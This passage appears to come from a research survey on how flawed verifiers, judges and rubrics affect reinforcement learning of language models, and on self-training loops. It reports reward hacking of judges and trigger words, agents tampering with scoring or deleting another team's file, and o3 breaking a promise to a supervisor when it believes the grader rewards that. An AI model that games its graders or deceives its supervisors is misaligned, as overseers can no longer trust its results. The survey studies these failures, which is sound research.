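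Many of the final checks look at an answer's format or whether its parts agree. On AIME, such features can help predict whether an answer is right, but they don't establish that it is. Training against these checks could reward a model for the wrong thing, as a reward model that favours long answers does. Still, when GPT-4.1 could run the checks on a draft before answering, its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench and from 36.7% to 43.3% on AIME.

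Testers can use a single correct solution to catch a verifier that rejects everything, and labelled wrong answers to catch one that accepts too much. To find an unnecessary rule, they need correct solutions that differ from each other. In the Django task, a correct fix to the file the agent had tested would have passed, so nobody would have noticed the ban on "\_\_init\_\_.py".

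## What training against a flawed verifier does

The harm a flawed verifier does in training depends more on which answers it gets wrong than on how often it is wrong. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, but a verifier that always accepts the same wrong answer trains the model to give that answer.

### Random errors shrink the signal

Suppose every wrong answer has the same chance *a* of passing, and every right answer has the same chance *b* of failing. Let *r* be the true reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer passes with probability 1 − *b* and a wrong one with probability *a*, so

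expected reward = *r*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *r*)*a* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*r*.

The first *a* is the same for every answer, so it disappears when the training procedure subtracts the group's average. This leaves the true reward multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. Since the TPR is 1 − *b* and the TNR is 1 − *a*, this factor equals TPR + TNR − 1, which is the VerifierBench score divided by 100.

If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.2, a right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.3. The difference is 0.5, half of what a perfect verifier would give. If *a* and *b* add up to 1, right and wrong answers earn the same and the model learns nothing useful. If they add up to more than 1, wrong answers earn more than right ones.

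Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to correct for this. The "backward" correction rearranges the equation above:

corrected reward = (verdict − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

In the example, a pass becomes (1 − 0.3)/0.5, or 1.4, and a failure becomes −0.6. A right answer then averages 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, exactly as with a perfect verifier. However, dividing by 0.5 doubles the gap between the two rewards, which doubles the random variation. Dividing by 0.1 would make it ten times as large. The "forward" correction reweights the training updates instead and needs only the false rejection rate. Cai and colleagues found that it learned faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

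DeepSeek's training procedure subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This removes any fixed shift or scaling, so it would cancel a correction made to the reward itself. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that corrections have to come after that step.

The survey also reports that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a factor of about 0.90. A language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a factor of 0.50. To estimate the false rejection rate during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck about 10% of the rule-based program's rejections. When they made a verifier reject correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction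 raised the trained model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain over the rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), named after DeepSeek's procedure, makes a similar correction using error rates from a small set of labelled answers. It applies the same pair of rates to every question, although real verifiers often make more mistakes on hard questions.

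### How much random error a model can tolerate

*Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, examines when verifier errors only slow learning and when they reverse it. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper's analysis predicts that a model learns more slowly as 1 − *a* − *b* shrinks, drifts when it reaches zero, and gets worse when it is negative. Experiments on writing code agreed, except that the kind of error also mattered. When 1 − *a* − *b* was 0.3, the model scored 16.0 if most errors were false rejections and 14.6 if most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with a correct verifier.

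Some models can learn even when many of their rewards are wrong. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed. The factor there is 0.4, and the theory predicts slower learning rather than a collapse.

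Results from Qwen models on MATH-500 call for caution. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. The Qwen model may have seen the problems before, since it could complete more than half of them from the first 60% of their text, but researchers still disagree about the cause. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

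Verifier errors may limit how accurate a model becomes as well as slow its learning, so more computing power may not make up for them. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this by training two small Qwen models on school mathematics with artificial verifier errors and varying the number of attempts per question. Accuracy remained lower with the errors, even with much more computing. A possible reason is that many training procedures penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, and this penalty doesn't weaken when the verifier's signal does. Gupta and Joshi note that under such a penalty the final accuracy depends on the verifier's error rates, so training for longer may not close the gap.

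### When the same answers always pass

Real verifiers rarely make mistakes at random. The banking verifier that left out the dispute query would reject the same correct solutions every time. In training, if a verifier rejects every attempt at a task, all the attempts get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the task. This wastes computing power but doesn't teach the model anything wrong.

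A verifier that accepts a particular wrong answer is more dangerous. Suppose it passes every right answer and also one popular wrong answer, and suppose training increases all passing answers in proportion until nothing else is left:

| Problem | Right | Popular wrong answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, before training | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Easy, after training | 91% | 9% | 0% |
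| Hard, before training | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| Hard, after training | 17% | 83% | 0% |

On the hard problem, the verifier initially accepts about 5% of wrong answers, which gives a factor of 0.95. It accepts the popular wrong answer every time, so that answer earns 1, the same reward as the right answer. If the errors were random, any wrong answer would earn 0.05 on average, and the model would learn the right answer. After training, every remaining wrong answer passes, so the true negative rate has fallen from 95% to zero even though the verifier hasn't changed. The model's final accuracy equals the verifier's precision before training.

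The damage can be worse when one trick works on every question. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a certain word. The trained model answered 0.6% of questions correctly, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct verifier. With a different word, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the word was rewarded only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it, because correct answers earned more reward.

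The researchers also tried switching to a correct verifier at regular intervals. Doing this every ten steps got a stalled model learning again, but preventing a collapse required a correct verifier every two steps, and even then the model kept using the word.

False rejections can also shape a model's behaviour if the model can find a way to avoid them. When a verifier rejected correct answers written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese.

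Models don't exploit every flaw in a verifier. Gupta and Joshi report a case where incomplete tests for short programs inflated the training reward by 8.4 points while accuracy on new problems barely changed. The wrongly accepted programs didn't become more common over 800 steps, which suggests that the model never found a general way to produce them. A model can exploit a verifier's mistake only if it sometimes produces an answer that triggers it, and testing the verifier on a fixed set of answers can't show whether the model will.

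### Over-optimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied a related problem in reward models. They measured how the true quality of answers changes as a system pushes a reward model's score higher. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights as the standard of true quality and called its output the gold score. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons, then optimized a language model against one of these and tracked both the smaller model's score and the gold score.

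They tried two methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far each had moved the answers from the original model's, they used *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gold scores followed these formulas:

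best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*),

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*).

The positive numbers α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The gold score rises at first, then falls as the term with β grows, even while the smaller reward model's score continues to rise.

For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, it peaks at 1 when *d* is 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. Choosing among more would lower the score. Gao and colleagues found the best-of-*n* formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the gold score for up to 60,000.

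Optimizing against larger reward models, or ones trained on more comparisons, led to better gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance from the original model. Penalizing that distance only had the same effect as stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings.

The fall in quality is evidence that the errors weren't simply random. Gao and colleagues show that if a reward model's score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher score still means higher expected quality. Such noise makes the real gain smaller than the measured gain, but it can't make expected quality fall. For example, if the noise varies as much as quality does, half of the measured gain is real.

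*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in *d*, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the amount of preference data affects the result.

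### Why more attempts don't help

A verifier's errors also matter without any training, when a system generates answers until one passes. Iyengar proved that the chance of submitting a right answer this way can't exceed the verifier's precision. To measure the effect in practice, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task with each of several models. They used the original tests as the verifier and checked the passing programs against a much larger set of tests.

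The weaker a model was, the more often its passing programs were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, many of the weaker models couldn't have matched GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

This is consistent with Iyengar's finding that the HumanEval tests passed a far larger share of GPT-4o's wrong programs than of a weak model's. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, not the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model gets 10 of 1,000 programs right and the tests pass 1.5% of the rest, or about 15. Then 60% of the passing programs are wrong. If a strong model gets 900 right and the tests pass 31% of its 100 wrong ones, only about 3% of the passing programs are wrong, because the strong model makes far fewer mistakes.

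Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for submitting a wrong program. If the penalty is four times the reward for a correct program, submitting one that passes is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. The problems that remain after several failed attempts are mostly hard ones, and a program that passes on a hard problem is less likely to be correct. The best limit on attempts was therefore often below ten, even when computing was free. For weak models and large penalties, it could be zero.

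The same limit affects training data. Developers who train a model on answers that passed a verifier also train it on the wrong answers the verifier accepted, and generating more answers doesn't lower their share of the data.

### Reward hacking with rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked false acceptances during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge model (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) to apply the rubrics. Every 25 steps, they had three leading models from different companies check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. They counted a criterion as falsely accepted only if all three models rejected it.

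| Judge used in training | Wrong new credits, medical | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. The percentages in the table are higher partly because they cover only new credits, but the rise during training shows that the model increasingly earned its reward from the judge's mistakes. Larger Qwen models showed the same pattern. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving.

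Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer implied but never stated, or accepted answers that were only on roughly the right topic.

Training with a stronger judge didn't make up for the flaws in the rubrics. Gupta and Joshi found that judges given a rubric preferred the model trained with the strong judge, but judges without one preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the rubrics' criteria rewarded answers for including something, so the model could gain points by adding material.

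Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the turning point without a panel of expensive judges. They measured how closely the model's usual answers resembled the ones it wrote when it could see the rubric. The resemblance stopped increasing at about the same time as the panel's scores, while the weak judge's score kept rising to the end.

How soon hacking begins depends on the flaw. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave judge models known biases. Gupta and Joshi report that models began to exploit six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. An AI agent that examined the training records, without access to the judge, flagged all six hacked runs.

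Other researchers try to prevent hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training starts. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which randomly leaves out some criteria at every step so that the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. Retraining the judge on known weaknesses can also help. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judge.

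### Reward-seeking

Training may also teach a model to consider the verifier itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward-seeking" for a tendency to act on beliefs about what the grader rewards, where the grader is whatever scores the model. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can cheat out of habit without considering the grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

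That makes reward-seeking hard to see, so the researchers gave models false beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and another party, such as the user, prefers the opposite style. The other set swaps the two preferences. If *f* is one of the styles, then

grader gap = (share of answers using *f* when the grader prefers *f*) − (share using *f* when the grader prefers the opposite).

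The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always sides with the grader, zero for one that ignores both preferences, and negative for one that sides with the other party.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average, the gap grew over the run, while the model's preferences between other parties changed much less. They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish its task without that tool. Højmark and colleagues report how often it broke the promise:

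| Stage of training | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Other researchers had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to reward-hack. This version also had a larger gap on one coding style than the original, at 86 points compared with 33. The gap changed far less in another model trained to reward-hack.

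The o3 results come from one training run, and the increase appeared on only some tests. They also don't show how a released model behaves after safety training. But they suggest a problem that a more accurate verifier might not solve. When the verifier rewards what developers want, a model that seeks reward and a model that shares the developers' aims get the same reward, so training can't favour one over the other.

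Finished models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of AI agents on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

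OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. These low rates show that a capable model need not cheat often on tasks like these. Gray Swan tested only the finished models, so it is unclear whether better verifiers, safety training or something else caused the low rates.

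Anthropic says reducing reward hacking during reinforcement learning gets harder as models advance. After cybersecurity incidents that its pre-release testing had not predicted, the company renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward bad behaviour.

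## Loops in which a model trains on verifiers it wrote

In a self-training loop, a model repeatedly proposes tasks, writes a verifier for them or judges the answers itself, attempts the tasks, and learns from the verdicts. A mistake in one round's verifier can therefore affect the model that writes the next one. The model can learn from the loop only if its verdicts are better than its answers (the generation-verification gap) or if something outside the model corrects the verdicts. The systems below differ mainly in that outside check.

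### Puzzles that Python can settle

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model invent and solve puzzles about short Python programs, without any problems written by people. Each puzzle has a program, an input and the output the program gives for that input. The system hides one of the three and the model has to supply it:

- **Output:** the model works out what the program returns.
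- **Input:** the model finds an input that gives the stated output. Any input that works is right.
- **Program:** the model sees some inputs, their outputs and a short description, and writes a program that fits them. The system also tests it on pairs the model hasn't seen.

The model proposes the program and the input, but Python computes the output. The system discards programs that crash, return nothing, use packages that could damage the machine, or give different outputs on two runs.

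Suppose the model tries to write a program that adds up a number's divisors, but for 36 the program counts 6 twice and returns 97 instead of 91. The answer 97 would be wrong in an answer key for a divisor problem, but it is right for a puzzle that asks what the program returns. The puzzles don't have to match anyone's intention, so they avoid the errors that occur when a verifier doesn't do what its writer intended. The description in the third kind of puzzle is an exception, because nothing checks that it fits the program.

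The model also earns a reward for proposing puzzles. If it solves a puzzle in a share *s* of its attempts, the reward is 1 − *s*, or zero if all attempts succeed or all fail. A puzzle it solves twice in eight attempts earns 0.75, and one it solves six times earns 0.25.

Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2% to 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems people collected. A model with 3 billion weights gained 5.7 points and one with 14 billion gained 13.2. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, where Qwen models have also improved with random rewards, so some of the gain may not come from the puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-written mathematics problems.

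Python runs the programs and checks the answers, but it doesn't check the model's reasoning. The verifier therefore couldn't flag the one case where the Llama model wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

### Testing a verifier on failures

Python can't check on its own whether an agent has carried out a customer's request, so a model that invents such tasks also has to write the condition for success. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B explore a set of software tools, such as those of an online shop, and then write an instruction, a verification function, a sample solution and three failure cases. The system runs the function on the solution and the failure cases, and keeps the task only if the solution passes and every failure case fails.

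| What the model writes | Filter | Tasks that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and verification function | The function runs | 47.7% |
| The same, plus a sample solution | The solution passes | 9.5% |
| The same, plus failure cases | The solution passes and the failures fail | 5.2% |

The full filter thus discards about 95% of the model's tasks. To see what was wrong with the tasks that passed, one of the researchers read 50 attempts at tasks from each version of the filter. Requiring a sample solution removed many impossible tasks but increased false acceptances, because overly lenient functions also meet that requirement. With failure cases added, the researcher found no false acceptances, although 50 attempts can't rule out a rate of a few percent.

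Many false rejections remained, usually because the instruction left something out. For example, "Help me return one of my latest orders" doesn't say which order, so an agent can return a reasonable one and still fail. False rejections did limited harm in the main experiment because it trained the model only on attempts that passed, so each false rejection wasted a single attempt.

After the model trained on 800 of its own tasks, its average success rate on four existing sets of test tasks rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. Its success rate rose from 16.2% to 44.9% at web browsing, but only from 2.5% to 4.2% at airline bookings. An earlier method, in which the model proposed tasks without exploring and judged the attempts itself, reached an average of only 12.9%.

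The software environment independently checks whether a task is possible, but not whether the verification function matches the instruction. The model that wrote the tasks also stayed fixed throughout, so this single round doesn't show whether the improved model would write better tasks or repeat its mistakes with more confidence.

### A grader for the grader's criticisms

A proof written in ordinary language can't be checked by running it, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began with human judgments in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound with minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its predicted score and the expert's.

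Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof 0 earns the full reward even if the faults it lists don't exist. The researchers therefore had experts score the verifier's criticisms too, and trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, on those scores. The verifier's reward then depended on both its proof scores and the meta-verifier's rating of its criticisms. The average quality of the criticisms, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but this may partly be because the verifier learned to write what the meta-verifier rates highly.

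Next, the researchers trained a model to write proofs and then assess its own work in the same format. The proof's score counts for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. A model that writes a worthless proof gets a reward of 0.24 if it correctly explains why the proof fails, and zero if it claims the proof is perfect.

As the proofs improved, their faults became harder for people to find, so the researchers automated the labelling:

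1. The verifier grades each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every grading that reports a fault, several times, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the lowest-scoring gradings hold up, the proof gets that lowest score. If no grading finds a real fault, it gets 1. The system discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the new labels agreed well with expert judgment. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of fault, every proof with that fault gets a 1, and the next verifier learns that such proofs are correct.

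The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results are much better evidence than the verifier's own scores. For the hardest problems, the model kept a pool of proofs, graded each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Two rounds of training without human labels therefore didn't ruin the verifier, but the results don't measure how much those rounds added.

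*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a later proof verifier that grades each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. If each grading independently had a 50% chance of missing a flaw, all eight would miss it 0.4% of the time. But a sound proof with a 95% chance of passing each grading would be accepted only 66% of the time.

### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric becomes less useful as a model improves, because more answers meet every criterion and the remaining differences in score may come from tricks. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a rubric writer alongside the model that answers. Both started from the same small Qwen3 model. At each step, the answering model wrote several answers to a medical question, and the rubric writer produced several rubrics. A separate judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored every answer against every rubric,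 and each answer's reward was its average score.

The rubric writer's reward has four equal parts. It earns more if:

- its rubric spreads the answers' scores apart;
- its criteria differ from one another;
- its rubric resembles the one physicians wrote for that question;
- answers revised with its rubric score higher on the physicians' rubric.

The last two parts are needed because a rubric could otherwise earn a high reward by separating answers on something irrelevant, such as how they begin. The researchers tested this with a version that never used the physicians' rubrics and used the generated rubric itself to measure the benefit of revision. The table gives results for the model with 4 billion weights.

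| Training | HealthBench, hard questions | Second medical test | Conversation (out of 10) | Strict instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 56.0% | 7.8 | 47.8% |
| Imitating a stronger model | 23.8% | 45.7% | 7.5 | 38.8% |
| Then fixed physicians' rubrics | 27.8% | 42.2% | 6.0 | 32.5% |
| Then changing rubrics, anchored | 36.6% | 60.5% | 7.7 | 53.9% |
| Then changing rubrics, no anchor | 34.0% | 41.7% | 6.6 | 34.5% |

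The version without an anchor and the model trained on the physicians' fixed rubrics both did well on HealthBench, the benchmark they trained on, but scored below the untrained model on the other three tests. Human-written criteria therefore don't prevent this narrowing by themselves. Only combining rubrics that changed with an anchor avoided most of it. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once, for a single pass through the questions, and used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge in both training and testing.

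Updating the verifier has helped elsewhere too. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026), which trains models to check images against descriptions, found that freezing the verifier lowered two benchmark averages by 1.7 and 1.2 points. It also warns that a verifier that changes with the model can reinforce its own mistakes.

### How errors compound

The simplest loop has no separate verifier. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a method that has a model answer each question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards every attempt that matches it.

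Suppose a model is trained on whichever of its own answers to a question is most common. If it gives the right answer 50% of the time and no wrong answer more than 20% of the time, the right answer wins the vote, and training makes it more common. On a harder question, the model might give the right answer 20% of the time and one wrong answer 35% of the time. The wrong answer then wins the vote, and training makes the right one rarer. In the next round, more of the model's answers agree, so it looks more confident in its mistake. This can explain why performance in such loops improves at first and then declines, as training moves on to questions where the most common answer is wrong.

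In the extreme case, the model learns to give the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on science questions, rewarding answers that matched the majority of the model's own attempts. By step 846, the model always answered 0. When asked how much sugar a solution needed, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. Its attempts all agreed, so they all earned full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same collapse to 0.

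*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that when one model both answers and judges, the reward can rise either because the answers improve or because the judging becomes more lenient. Training doesn't distinguish between the two, so the model may end up approving nearly everything. *Code-A1* (2026) describes a similar failure in code, where a model that writes both programs and tests learns to write trivial tests. *Code-A1* instead trains two models, rewarding one for passing tests and the other for exposing defects.

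### What contains the errors, and for how long

Those who think such loops can work argue that running code, checking for consistency or adding a little expert data keeps the errors small. The experiments varied widely in length, and a "round" can mean anything from a few training steps to a complete retraining.

| Loop | Outside check | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python computes the answers | More than 200 steps | The 7- and 14-billion-weight models were still improving; the smallest had levelled off |
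| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Expert scores in earlier rounds | Two rounds without human labels | Strong results, graded by experts |
| EvoRubrics | Physicians' rubrics | One pass through the data | Gains on most tests |

Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, followed a voting loop for longer. One copy of Qwen3-8B wrote mathematics questions and another answered each one several times, with the most common answer used as the key. A filter kept a question only if its leading answer had at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. The answering model's average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 63.4% to 69.5% in three rounds, then slipped to 68.0% by the seventh, losing about a quarter of the gain but not collapsing. In a version with a looser filter, the share of correct labels fell from 83% after the first round to 65% after the fifth, judged against answers that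 people had checked.

Wei and colleagues then gave the question writer a record of past mistakes. A separate model compiled it by comparing failed attempts with ones that agreed with the majority, and noting recurring mistakes for new questions to target. With this record and the same filter, the average reached 72.3% in the fifth round before falling to 71.4% in the seventh. The peak was higher than without the record, and the decline began two rounds later. On the fifth round's questions, adding the record to the version with the looser filter raised the share of correct labels from 65% to 72%, and the stricter filter raised it to 75%. The loop trained without labelled answers, but the researchers used 600 labelled questions to choose which round's model to keep.

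Falling label accuracy doesn't always make the model worse. In *VisPlay* (2025), which trains models on questions about images, estimated label accuracy fell from 72% to 61% while the model's accuracy on the first round's questions rose from 44% to 49%. The questions were getting harder, so more wrong labels were to be expected. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), which works from easier questions towards harder ones, label accuracy rose over three rounds. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that voting can sometimes replace verified answers, but says it is unsettled when this works.

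The structure of a task also matters. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) had models build labels for larger problems out of smaller ones. For finding routes through a grid, 99.1% of these labels were right in the first round and 93.8% in the twelfth. Every label the model produced directly was wrong. For commands in Bash, a language for controlling computers, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 80.6% in three rounds.

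Small amounts of human data have helped modestly. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, a loop called R-Few, which guides the question writer with a few human examples, averaged 55.1% across nine benchmarks, against 53.8% for a similar loop without human examples. Absolute Zero scored 52.8%, even though Python computed the correct answers to its puzzles. Those puzzles are about code, while the benchmarks test mathematics and general knowledge, so correct verdicts don't guarantee that a model is practising the skills being tested.

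An outside check can also fail if it gives partial credit for answers that are close. In *PhysEvolve* (2026), a model trained for 100 rounds on physics questions. A simulator supplied the correct answers, and the model scored higher the closer it came to them. On questions about what would happen next, its average reward was 0.373, yet it never gave an exactly correct answer. It had learned to often repeat the objects' starting velocities, which were close enough to earn partial credit.

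Few studies would detect this kind of drift. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies of self-improving AI. In 14 of them, the system could change its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of those 14 reported no fixed outside reference for the changes. Only ten of the 90 compared the loop's own score with an outside score for the same rounds, and only 20 ran the whole loop more than once and tested the results.
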